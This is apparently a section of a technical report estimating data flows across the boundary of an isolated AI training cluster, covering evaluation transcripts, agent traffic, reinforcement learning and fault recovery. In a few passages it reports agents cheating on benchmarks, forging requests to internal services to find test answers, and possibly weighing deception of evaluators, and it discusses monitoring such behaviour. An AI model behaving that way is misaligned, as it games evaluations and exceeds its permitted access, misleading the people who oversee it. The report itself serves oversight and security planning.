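An average of 20,000 tokens is low for agents, which may read dozens of files or web pages in a single task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents on nine benchmarks, has 2.5 billion tokens of logs from 21,730 agent runs, or about 115,000 tokens per run (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

That average is probably too high. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that HAL's software had counted tokens twice in 70 of 134 sets of runs. An agent also usually rereads the conversation at every step, so a total across all its model calls counts the same text many times.

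Three collections report the length of the recorded text instead. *TrajLong* (2026) describes coding and web-search transcripts for training agents, *Interlock* (2026) covers long tasks with many tool calls, and *IdeaTrail* (2026) covers agents that develop research ideas.

| Collection | Transcripts | Average tokens | Total at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrajLong*, coding | 127,153 | 82,590 | 42 GB |
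| *TrajLong*, search | 159,017 | 65,910 | 42 GB |
| *Interlock* | 32,370 | 84,293 | 10.9 GB |
| *IdeaTrail*, text only | 1,170 | 78,800 | 0.37 GB |

About 80,000 tokens, or 320 kilobytes, is therefore a reasonable estimate for an agent's transcript. The suite's average of 20,000 tokens would result if 23% of the tasks were agent tasks of that length and the rest took 2,000 tokens each. If every task were an agent task, testing 20 checkpoints a week would produce 91 gigabytes of transcripts a day.

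Some transcripts are much longer. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Even with only 40 tasks and ten attempts at each, the transcripts could have reached 4 gigabytes in total.

File formats add to the size. The *IdeaTrail* transcripts grow from 92 million tokens to 136 million when stored as JSON, a common format that labels every field. Much of the added text is repetitive, so it should compress well.

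Repeated attempts also multiply the volume. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) covers only four tasks, but its experiments with different models and agent designs produced 18,240 transcripts. At 80,000 tokens each, they would total 5.8 gigabytes, more than a day's allowance for the whole cluster.

By contrast, pass/fail results take almost no space. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 HAL runs using one pass/fail result per run. At one bit each, the results would take up under 4 kilobytes, while the transcripts would take up around 10 gigabytes.

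### Who needs the full text?

Researchers need transcripts to find out why a model failed, or whether the test was faulty. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a benchmark where agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. The faults included ambiguous instructions and reference answers that broke the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

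They began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially where stronger agents did relatively worse. This step needs only per-task results, so a researcher outside the cluster could use the 10-megabyte file to pick out suspicious tasks and then request a few transcripts.

**Human raters** compare a model's answers, so they need the full text rather than a summary. For the 100,000 comparisons a day estimated earlier, they would need 4 gigabytes of answers a day. Researchers also like to read samples during a run. If each of the 1,000 runs produced 50 answers of 500 tokens, four times a day, these samples would add 0.4 gigabytes a day.

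**Safety teams** look for behaviour that a successful result can conceal. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent might consider deceiving its evaluators and then answer honestly. Only its reasoning would show that it had considered deception.

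Outside evaluators need transcripts to check a lab's conclusions and their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, warns in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that average pass rates can hide important nuances. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tools. At 80,000 tokens each, that many transcripts would total 2 gigabytes. A lab could export one such set a month without much difficulty.

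### What scores can hide

On HAL's airline benchmark, a general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points lower than an agent built for the benchmark. Liu traced the gap to the grading software, which ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways. The general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so the software graded 51% of them and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the remaining conversations, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap disappeared.

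A small addition to the per-task results would have exposed the problem, which was not visible in the scores. Liu recommends reporting the fraction of attempts the software graded and the version of the grading code it used. Both would fit easily into 100 bytes per task.

The correction required the saved conversations, so an isolated lab should keep its transcripts inside even if it exports only the results. At 20 checkpoints a week, a year of transcripts would take 8.3 terabytes, which is little for a cluster that stores petabytes of training data.

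Transcripts can also be wrong. Liu found that 68% of the public HAL airline records included actions the grader had performed while checking the answer. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. A reviewer who received only these records would have credited the agent with the grader's actions.

### Export the transcripts or bring the reviewers inside?

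Even with unlimited bandwidth, people could not read all of this text. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used language models to look for cheating in its evaluations because it had too many transcripts to review by hand. Inside an isolated cluster, similar models could read every transcript and send out only their findings.

The computing cost would be small. The suite produces 2 billion tokens per checkpoint. At the accelerator speed assumed earlier for screening datasets, a grading model that uses 50 billion parameters per token (also an assumption) would need

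**2 × 50 billion × 2 billion ÷ 400 trillion per second ≈ 5.8 accelerator-days**

For 20 checkpoints a week, about 17 of the cluster's 100,000 accelerators would be enough.

People still have to check the graders. Dubois and colleagues report that language models are promising at detecting explicit signs of cheating, but that their performance varies and subtler signs are harder to detect. Keyword searches are even less reliable. The researchers searched for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but found only some of them because the models had refused in many different ways.

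A lab could combine the two methods by having the graders flag 1% of the transcripts and exporting those along with a random 1%. That comes to 160 megabytes per checkpoint, or 0.46 gigabytes a day. If the graders and the random draw both picked mostly long agent runs, it could reach 1.8 gigabytes.

The random sample lets people look for problems that the graders missed, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one task in 1,000, but it will almost certainly include several examples of a fault that affects one task in 100.

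Human reviewers could also work inside the boundary. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires people with unescorted access to areas that handle protected information to hold the highest of five clearance levels and to work in pairs. This could be a serious obstacle for an outside evaluator that wants to bring in a specialist for a week. Placing reviewers in the draft's outer zone would not save outbound capacity, because the transcripts would still have to leave the Weight Enclave.

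Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts, with sensitive details removed. An evaluator would also need some assurance that the lab had not chosen only favourable examples. The lab could export a 32-byte digest of every transcript as soon as a test finished, and the evaluator could then choose which transcripts to see. The digests would total 3.2 megabytes per checkpoint. The evaluator could use them to check whether the lab had changed a transcript since the test, but not whether the original record was accurate.

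### Cutting down the text before export

Thiergart and colleagues suggest stripping out thinking tokens, aggregating results, and extracting only the necessary information. How much each method reduces the data volume depends on the kind of task.

**Stripping the reasoning** shrinks the text most when difficult questions have short answers. If a model uses 9,500 tokens of reasoning to write a 500-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the text by 95%. Agent transcripts would shrink much less. In *TrajLong*, only 22.5% of the tokens in coding transcripts and 9.8% in search transcripts are examples for a model to imitate. The agent presumably wrote these tokens, while the rest are instructions, files, web pages and program output. Removing all of an agent's reasoning would therefore shorten a typical coding transcript by less than a quarter.

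This method also removes the text that safety teams most need to see. A lab could let graders inside the cluster read the reasoning first, then export the passages they flag.

Sending per-task results instead of transcripts makes the data 800 times smaller. Reducing those results further to a few averages would save only another 29 megabytes a day and would remove the details that help researchers find faulty tasks.

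**Extracting only what is needed** could mean leaving out files and web pages that a reviewer can get elsewhere. Keeping only the parts the agent presumably wrote would reduce an average coding transcript from 330 kilobytes to 74. But Kirgis and colleagues warn that reviewers can misjudge an agent if important parts of the record are missing. For instance, reviewers need to see an agent's full instructions to tell whether it cheated.

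Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns before and after a moment of interest. The *Interlock* transcripts average about 28 turns of roughly 3,000 tokens, so an 11-turn excerpt would be about 40% of the transcript. For agent transcripts, choosing fewer reduces the data volume much more than shortening each one.

Exporting less text also protects the model from distillation. The SL5 draft includes a model's outputs among the assets that need protection. One test of the suite produces 100,000 transcripts, about ten times the minimum Anthropic gives for a successful distillation attack.

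### Interpretability data has to stay inside

For 1 billion tokens, at one layer with 10,000 values per token and 2 bytes per value, activations take up

**1 billion × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes**

This is ten times the size of the reference cluster's weights, so it would take ten years to leave under the one-year limit. It would be 32 terabytes at the 16,000 values per layer assumed earlier for the cluster's model.

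Real projects can need much more. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of interpretability tools for open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The announcement gives no breakdown, but activations probably account for most of this data. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes training the tools on activations from three places in every layer of five models. Under the one-year limit, exporting 110 petabytes would take 55,000 years.

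Many of these tools are sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into patterns, called features, that often correspond to recognisable concepts. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) found that such networks can be trained on a smaller set of activations, used repeatedly, with little loss of quality. This cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in most of the experiments. At best, the 20-terabyte example would shrink to about 310 gigabytes, which would still take 57 days to leave the cluster. The largest networks tested needed more varied data, so reusing activations reduced storage only by a factor of 4 to 8.

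A smaller set may also leave out rare features. Koriagin and colleagues note that if tokens were independent, a feature that appears with probability *p* would be missing from a set of *U* tokens with probability (1 − *p*)^*U*. A feature that appears once in 100 million tokens would therefore have a 67% chance of being missing from a set of 40 million. If that feature were a sign of dangerous behaviour, repeating the data would not help a safety team find it.

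Even small academic projects produce a lot of data. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) reports about 440 gigabytes of activations from generating 52,500 images. The study needed activations from only six of the 50 steps used to generate each image, but those came to more than 50 gigabytes, which would take over nine days to send out of the cluster.

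The finished tools can be too large as well. The Gemma Scope 2 tools have more than 1 trillion parameters in total. At 2 bytes each, they would take up at least 2 terabytes, as much as the reference cluster's protected model. Researchers outside would have only charts, descriptions of features and short examples to work with.

### The daily total

The table compares exporting everything with the reduced exports described above. It also assumes that:

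- graders inside take over 90% of the answer comparisons, leaving 10,000 a day for human raters outside;
- an outside evaluator receives 6,390 agent transcripts a month;
- interpretability researchers collect one 20-terabyte set of activations a week and export 0.1 gigabytes of findings a day.

| Exported data | Everything, GB per day | Reduced, GB per day |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and per-task results | 0.03 | 0.03 |
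| Test transcripts | 23 | 0.46 |
| Sample answers from runs | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Answers for human raters | 4 | 0.4 |
| Transcripts for an outside evaluator | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Interpretability data or findings | 2,900 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **about 2,900** | **1.5** |

The reduced exports would use a little over a quarter of the one-year limit. If the selected test transcripts were mostly long agent runs, the total would rise to about 2.8 gigabytes, or half the limit.

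## How much traffic do AI agents doing research create?

If an agent's tools are on the other side of the cluster boundary, every command must cross in full or the agent can't continue its work. The lab has more choice with transcripts of finished work, which it can sample or leave inside the cluster.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a test. An execution system runs it, usually in a sandbox that keeps the agent's code away from other machines, and returns the output to the model, which writes the next action. An agent program passes messages between the model and the execution system and keeps the conversation history.

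The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues keeps AI-run experiments out of the Weight Enclaves, so data crosses the inner edge twice in each turn of the loop. The action goes out and counts against the outbound limit, and then the result comes in.

DeepSeek already separates the two sides in a similar way, though on an ordinary network. Huang and colleagues explain that trusted servers run the model and sandboxes run the code it writes. The only permitted path between them is a service that handles every command and result.

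### The text agents write

Suppose each of the reference cluster's 10,000 agents writes 50 tokens per second without a pause, and all of that text leaves the enclave:

**10,000 agents × 50 tokens × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 173 gigabytes a day**

This is 31 times the one-year limit of 5.5 gigabytes a day. An outbound limit high enough to allow this much traffic would also let the 2 terabytes of weights leave in under 12 days.

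Much of the text can stay inside the cluster. A model often reasons at length before it acts, but the sandbox needs only the action, and the agent program can usually work without the reasoning too. *TurnCost* (2026), an analysis of 207,489 coding-agent transcripts, treats reasoning as text that the model writes once and that isn't included in the next request. If we assume that a tenth of the tokens are actions and keep the rest inside, the outbound flow falls to 17 gigabytes a day, still three times the one-year limit.

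Real agents also wait for their tools. If they wait half the time, both totals halve. But an agent that writes long programs would have a share of actions above a tenth.

Recordings of agents at work give another way to estimate the flow. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents' median output per step (one call to the model) was 252 tokens for Claude and 184 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The total depends on the average, which is higher. In the released traces, which cover 43 developers, *TokTier* (2026) counts 186.9 million output tokens over 357,161 steps, or about 520 per step. At that average, the one-year limit would allow each of the 10,000 agents about 260 steps a day, or one every five and a half minutes. A coding agent normally takes its next step within seconds or minutes.

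### Packaging can outweigh the text

These estimates count only the text, but software usually wraps text in labels before sending it. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimated the effect for a group of 256 accelerators serving a language model. Based on speeds that DeepSeek published for its own models, the group would write about 385,000 tokens per second. Chat services often stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. In a common format, every token travels in its own message with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name. Cankaya's example uses 228 characters to deliver the word "Hello", which he rounds up to 250 bytes per token:

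**385,000 tokens per second × 250 bytes × 8 bits = 0.77 gigabits per second**

At 4 bytes per token, the same text would need 12 megabits per second, so the packaging makes the traffic more than 60 times larger.

The estimate is for a service that answers customers and leaves out training metrics, code and tool results, so it can't show how much data a research cluster exchanges. Cankaya himself allowed for 100 times as much traffic when he worked out the cost of monitoring a data center's edge.

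The packaging still matters for research agents because many agent programs use the same interfaces as chat services. If the reference cluster's agents streamed all their text in this format, their 173 gigabytes a day would become 10.8 terabytes, an average of 1 gigabit per second.

Agents have little use for streaming. It lets a person start reading before the answer is complete, but a sandbox can't run a command until all of it arrives. If the enclave sends a 250-token action in one message, it takes about 1.25 kilobytes, including 250 bytes of labels. Streaming the same action would take 62.5 kilobytes.

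At least one developer already sends whole messages between networks, although for a different reason. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a hub that connects sandboxes on one network with the model on another and forwards each request only once it is complete. In stress tests with large messages, this cut the rate of failed deliveries to zero.

### The same history, sent again and again

A language model doesn't remember earlier requests by itself. At each turn it needs the whole conversation so far, and many agent programs simply send all of it again. If a task takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the program has sent

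**2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens**

This is about 10 megabytes of text for a history of 0.4 megabytes. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, and agents often take more than 50. In *TurnCost*, the median ranged from 60 to 134 turns, depending on the model and the agent program. With 134 turns of the same size, the program would send 18 million tokens.

Measurements of real use also show agents reading far more than they write. *TokTier* analyses traces containing 54.9 billion input tokens, or 294 for every token the models wrote. The median step with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reused 126,180 tokens of earlier text and added 857 new ones. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) reports that each request from a person led to an average of 3.76 turns and a million tokens.

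The repeated history crosses the boundary only if the agent program runs outside the enclave and the model runs inside, in which case it is inbound. At 294 tokens in for each token out, the reference cluster's agents would send about 51 terabytes a day into the enclave, or 4.7 gigabits per second. That needs a fast inbound link but uses none of the outbound limit. Cankaya could ignore incoming prompts because the packaged answers were so much larger, but with agents the incoming text can be the larger flow even if the answers are streamed.

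Model providers already keep a processed copy of recent history, called a prefix cache, to avoid repeating the computation. This doesn't necessarily reduce network traffic, because the program may still send the full text so the server can find the matching copy. An isolated lab could store the conversation inside the enclave and have the program send only new text. In the *TokTier* totals, about 2.34 billion input tokens were not in the cache. At that ratio, the inbound flow would be 2.2 terabytes a day, or about 200 megabits per second. This is probably an overestimate, because the uncached tokens include old text that had to be processed again after caches expired during long pauses.

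Running the agent program away from the model lets it survive when the model is interrupted. Huang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's agent programs used to run alongside the model, on accelerators that other jobs could take over at short notice, so an interruption could end a program halfway through a long task. Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, the programs run next to the sandboxes and survive the interruption. In an SL5 layout, the same design would put them outside the enclave.

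If a program inside the enclave consults a model outside and resends the conversation history each time, every copy is outbound traffic. About 540 tasks like the 50-turn example would use up one day's allowance under the one-year limit.

### Three ways to send less

If the experiments run in sandboxes inside the enclave, commands and results never cross its edge. Only reports to people have to leave, and one 2,000-token report a day from each agent would total 80 megabytes a day. The stored environments are large, but they are imports. The lab wouldn't need many machines, because sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, with about 160 servers, can run 380,000 sandboxes at once.

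The main obstacle is the SL5 draft's rule that only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, which excludes commands an agent has just written. Incidents at DeepSeek suggest that the rule is sensible, since in an enclave they would happen close to the weights. Huang and colleagues report that agents looking for test answers tried to forge requests to the platform's internal services. Another agent, searching files with an ordinary command, triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel.

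A lab could instead put the sandboxes on separate machines, connect them to the enclave by one closely checked path, and apply the outbound limit around both. Unsigned code would stay off the machines that hold the weights, and the agents' commands would no longer count toward the outbound limit. Thiergart and colleagues do not propose this arrangement. Weights that leaked into the sandbox area would still be behind the limit, but an attacker would have much more software to exploit there.

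Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model write a high-level plan and that less capable models in the outer zone carry it out. If each agent sent ten 2,000-token plans a day, the total would be 0.8 gigabytes a day. The less capable models would exchange commands and results outside the enclave.

However, the weaker models may do the work badly. For example, a plan might call for a new way to divide a model among accelerators, and the difficult part could be getting the code to run. After each failure, a report also goes back to the protected model, which has to write a new plan. The method saves the most on experiments that are routine to carry out but hard to think of.

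An isolated lab could let its research agent send out only job requests. The tuning agent that Fan and colleagues built at Amazon works in a sandbox and can reach the training cluster only through a broker, a program that accepts jobs from a single tuning project, checks each job's specification and logs every request. An isolated lab could place a similar broker at the inner edge, with the agent program and the model inside the enclave and the jobs outside.

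Job requests are small, and the number of accelerators limits their number. On one model, Amazon's agent averaged 13.3 jobs and 203 accelerator-hours per project, or about 15 accelerator-hours per job. The reference cluster could complete about 160,000 such jobs a day if all its accelerators ran them around the clock. The requests would total 0.16 gigabytes a day at an assumed 1 kilobyte each, or 3.4 gigabytes if each also carried 20 kilobytes of changed code.

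A broker doesn't reduce the traffic between the agent program and the model, so this saving depends on keeping both in the enclave. Amazon's broker also lets the agent read files in the training software by running commands on the cluster, which is more access than an isolated lab would want to give. A lab could store a copy of those files inside the enclave and remove that permission.

Fan and colleagues checked 36 tuning projects and found that the sandbox and broker refused every request a project made for files or cluster resources that weren't its own. This is encouraging, but the check covered only ordinary tuning software, and a state attacker would try much harder.

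The table compares the outbound flows for 10,000 agents, using the assumptions above. The last three rows need one of the special arrangements.

| What leaves the enclave | GB per day | Share of the one-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| All text, streamed at 250 bytes per token | 10,800 | 1,970 times |
| All text, at 4 bytes per token | 173 | 31 times |
| Actions only, a tenth of the text | 17 | 3 times |
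| Ten plans per agent | 0.8 | 15% |
| Job requests with changed settings only | 0.16 | 3% |
| Reports only, with sandboxes behind the limit | 0.08 | 1.5% |

### Reinforcement learning needs the same loop

Models also act as agents during reinforcement learning, where each attempt at a task is called a rollout. According to *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, a rollout requires dozens of exchanges between the model and its environment.

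The volume could be larger than that of the research agents. One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. Suppose each hosts one rollout with 30 actions, and each action has *TraceLab*'s median length for Claude:

**3 million rollouts × 30 actions × 252 tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 91 gigabytes a day**

If the sandboxes were outside the enclave, these actions would need 16 times the one-year limit. The figure is rough because some of DeepSeek's sandboxes serve other purposes and a lab may run several such units.

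During training, the model has to take the actions itself rather than send out plans or job requests, because training works by reinforcing what it did. The lab therefore has to let the actions out or bring the sandboxes behind the limit. The SL5 draft does not specify where practice environments should run, but the commands in them are unsigned code, so its rules would presumably keep those environments out of the enclave.

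Generating rollouts outside the cluster would mean sending model weights out, even if only finished transcripts and scores came back in. The machines that generate rollouts need the model, and they need new copies as it learns. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the trainer uses the completed rollouts and then sends updated weights to the servers that produce the next ones. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that these updates have to be regular, or the rollouts will come from an outdated model.

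Each full update from the reference cluster would be 2 terabytes and take a year to leave. Even far smaller models are slow to send. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a training run spread over distant sites in which sending a 62-gigabyte model to the rollout machines took an average of 14 minutes per round. That is about 590 megabits per second, more than 1,000 times the rate at which the reference cluster's update would leave.

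Developers can shrink the updates by sending only the weights that changed, along with their positions. This works because a single round of reinforcement learning often leaves most of the stored weights unchanged. Hu and colleagues calculate that if 99% of the weights stay the same, the update is about 100 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a system that can pass such updates between clusters through shared storage.

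For the reference cluster, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 20 gigabytes per update, or almost four days of the outbound allowance. The more basic problem is that a machine needs the rest of the model to use a small update, so rollout machines outside the enclave would hold a complete, current copy of the weights that the enclave is supposed to protect. They would need their own enclave, and the SL5 draft forbids network links between enclaves.

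### How fast the flow could grow

The assumed 10,000 agents amount to ten per researcher, which evidence from 2026 suggests could soon be too few. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), published in September, reports the company's own estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project from April in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum.

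Agents are also working for longer at a time, which adds turns and makes re-sent histories much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

OpenAI published its own measurements in November, in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their abilities were uneven, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software. That failure rate is a reason for caution about leaving the coding to weaker models outside the enclave.

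Udinmwen also reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. The *TokTier* data allow a rough estimate of how much text that buys. Rereading cached history accounted for 59.5% of the cost of the recorded sessions. Assuming rereading costs $0.50 per million tokens, the sessions cost about $236 per million tokens written. At that rate, $23,000 buys about 97 million tokens, roughly what 22 agents would produce by each writing 50 tokens per second all day. At 4 bytes per token, that is 0.39 gigabytes, and 14 such researchers would fill the one-year limit if all the text left the enclave.

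The cluster could run far more than 10,000 agents. Ten thousand agents together write 500,000 tokens per second, which would take about 330 accelerators at the speeds in Cankaya's estimate. A 2-trillion-parameter model would probably need more, but still a small share of the cluster's 100,000. If the lab gave half its accelerators to agents and reached the same speeds, it could run about 1.5 million agents. They would write 26 terabytes of text a day, and even ten short plans from each would total 120 gigabytes. Job requests would not grow in the same way, because the agents would leave fewer accelerators free to run the jobs.

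## Which transfers are urgent, and which can wait?

An agent can't take its next step until the result of its last command arrives, while a monthly web crawl could usually arrive a week late without delaying anyone's work. The table sorts the main flows by how late they can arrive and still be useful. The delays are rough judgements, and the sizes are for the reference cluster.

| Longest useful delay | Transfer | Direction | Typical size |
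|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Agent commands and results | two-way | 1 KB per command |
| Seconds | Live debugging in a text terminal | two-way | 10 KB per screen |
| Minutes | Fault alarms | outbound | up to 10 KB |
| Minutes | Orders to stop or restart a run | inbound | under 1 KB |
| Hours | Code fixes | inbound | 20 KB to 50 MB |
| Hours | Evaluation results | outbound | 10 MB per checkpoint |
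| Days | Package mirror updates | inbound | 1 TB a month |
| Days or weeks | Datasets | inbound | 260 TB a month |

Small transfers tend to be urgent. Someone deciding whether to stop a run needs only a few facts, such as which machine failed and when. Large transfers are mostly raw material that the lab knows weeks ahead it will need, so it can build up a stock. If a run takes 40 days to work through the 120-terabyte text corpus, a week's supply is 21 terabytes. With that much stored inside the cluster, training could continue for a week with the boundary closed.

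Some urgent transfers are large. Each agent command is tiny, but 10,000 agents could send 17 gigabytes of them a day. A complete crash dump from one server could reach a terabyte, and an engineer outside would want it immediately, but under the one-year limit it would take six months to leave. An emergency patch of 2 gigabytes can enter in 16 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. If it changes the bottom layer of 50 container images, though, sending the rebuilt images takes over two hours. Rebuilding them inside the cluster avoids that transfer.

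Small messages can also get stuck behind large ones. At a steady 0.5 megabits per second, a 10-kilobyte alarm takes a sixth of a second to leave. If a 1-gigabyte file is ahead of it, the alarm waits over four hours. The lab can prevent this by splitting large files into small pieces and sending alarms between them.

### How often large training runs stop

Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators is the usual example of how often large runs fail. The published counts of its interruptions cover 54 days. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives 419, while *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites one every 2.78 hours, which works out to 466. The higher figure presumably includes planned stops, such as maintenance.

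Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, the system the Chinese technology company ByteDance uses to keep its training jobs running. Meta has since published figures for much larger jobs in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

| Training job | Accelerators | Interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, over three months | 9,600 | about 2 a day | up to 97% |
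| Meta, ordinary restarts | about 32,000 | about 9 a day | 95–97% |
| Meta, ordinary restarts | about 100,000 | about 80 a day | 44% |
| Meta, new method | about 98,000 | about 80 a day | 80% |

In most large training runs, every accelerator has to work at the same time. If one fails, they all stop, load the last checkpoint and resume from there. At 100,000 accelerators, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 minutes for training between failures.

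The new method divides the cluster into groups of thousands of accelerators, and each group has its own copy of the model. When a machine fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue. The returning group copies the current state from neighbouring groups and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes.

The 18-minute figure may be pessimistic. The 32,000-accelerator job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, the reference cluster's 12,500 servers would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. But *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, cites an estimate that network link failures alone could stop a 100,000-accelerator job within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. By any of these estimates, a run that fills the reference cluster will stop dozens of times a day.

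### What an idle hour costs

Assume that an accelerator costs 2 dollars an hour:

**100,000 accelerators × $2 = $200,000 per idle hour**

With 80 failures a day, ten-minute recoveries would waste over 13 hours, or about $2.7 million. Three-minute recoveries would waste four hours, or $0.8 million. If every recovery also had to wait half an hour for a reply from outside the cluster, the waits would total 40 hours for each day's failures, and the run would hardly progress.

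These costs apply when one run occupies the whole cluster. If 1,000 runs share the accelerators equally, each run has 100, and an hour's delay to one run costs $200. A lab could reasonably let a small experiment wait until morning.

### Repair inside the boundary

Most failures need no help from outside if the repair system is in the cluster. ByteRobust works through these steps:

1. Software on each machine checks the operating system every 2 seconds, the accelerators every 10 and the network every 30. Without these checks, the training software typically notices a failure only after a timeout of about 10 minutes.
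2. If the evidence clearly points to one machine, a controller removes it and brings in a standby machine with the software already installed. For a job on 1,024 machines, Wan and colleagues kept four on standby, enough for 99% of the simultaneous failures they expected.
3. If the cause is unclear, the controller stops the job and runs tests. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the job on the same machines.
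4. If the job fails again, the controller goes back to an earlier version of the code.
5. As a last resort, it reruns a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines to find the one that causes the fault.

An isolated lab could run all of this inside if the standby machines, checkpoints, container images and earlier code versions are also there. In two large ByteDance jobs, ByteRobust resolved 300 incidents, 249 of them (83%) by replacing machines or going back to old code. The other 51 were changes that people made to the code or data. The count leaves out any incidents ByteRobust failed to resolve, so the share that needed no outside help may be lower.

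Often a failed job can be restarted without replacing any hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large ByteDance jobs, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 accelerators, which found that it could fix 73%.

Fast local storage speeds up loading a checkpoint after a failure, but loading may be a small part of the delay. In a restart described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), restoring the checkpoint took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the next completed training step.

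Finding the faulty machine also works best inside the cluster. Meta's diagnostic tool collects records from every accelerator every 5 to 20 seconds and analyses them in under 5 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. The records typically take up less than 1 megabyte per accelerator, but a single set for the reference cluster could reach 100 gigabytes, which would take 18 days to send out under the one-year limit.

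Some faults need experts to diagnose them. An accelerator can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems of this kind to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. But training need not stop for that long. When a ByteDance job froze during an evaluation, ByteRobust removed six suspect machines and restarted the job. Engineers then tested the six for several days and found defective cores in two. Choosing which machines to remove was urgent, but it did not require an explanation of the fault.

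People inside the boundary can handle much of what automation cannot. Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, supplier technicians without the highest clearance would need a constant escort. Because of the draft's rule about working in pairs, the lab would need two people on site around the clock, which takes about ten employees. At an assumed $500,000 each, employing them for a year would cost the same as leaving the whole cluster idle for 25 hours.

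Alarms about a model's behaviour can follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activations at every token it generates, with more powerful AI systems investigating anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system raising a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In an isolated cluster, the detectors would have to run next to the model, because the activations are far too large to export. If the staff who can pause the activity are also inside, nothing urgent has to cross the boundary.

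### Code fixes and emergency patches

People often change the code while a model is training. Changes to code or data made up 17.3% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months. ByteRobust stops training at once for an urgent bug fix. Less urgent changes wait until a failure forces a restart, or for 24 hours at most. In tests on up to 16,384 accelerators, restarting with new code took about a minute, while stopping and rescheduling the job took 8 to 13 minutes.

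Waiting like this suits an isolated cluster. If reviewers take six hours to approve an optimisation, the old version keeps running and no accelerators sit idle. If a bug stops the run, the lab can go back to an earlier signed version while it reviews the fix. But if every approved version has the bug, the run has to wait for new code, leaving accelerators idle.

Hardware suppliers' fixes can become urgent too. Meta found a firmware bug that made solid-state drives stop accepting new data. Its automation removed the affected servers, which gave engineers time to deal with the cause. Removing servers would not work if the bug hit most of the drives at once.

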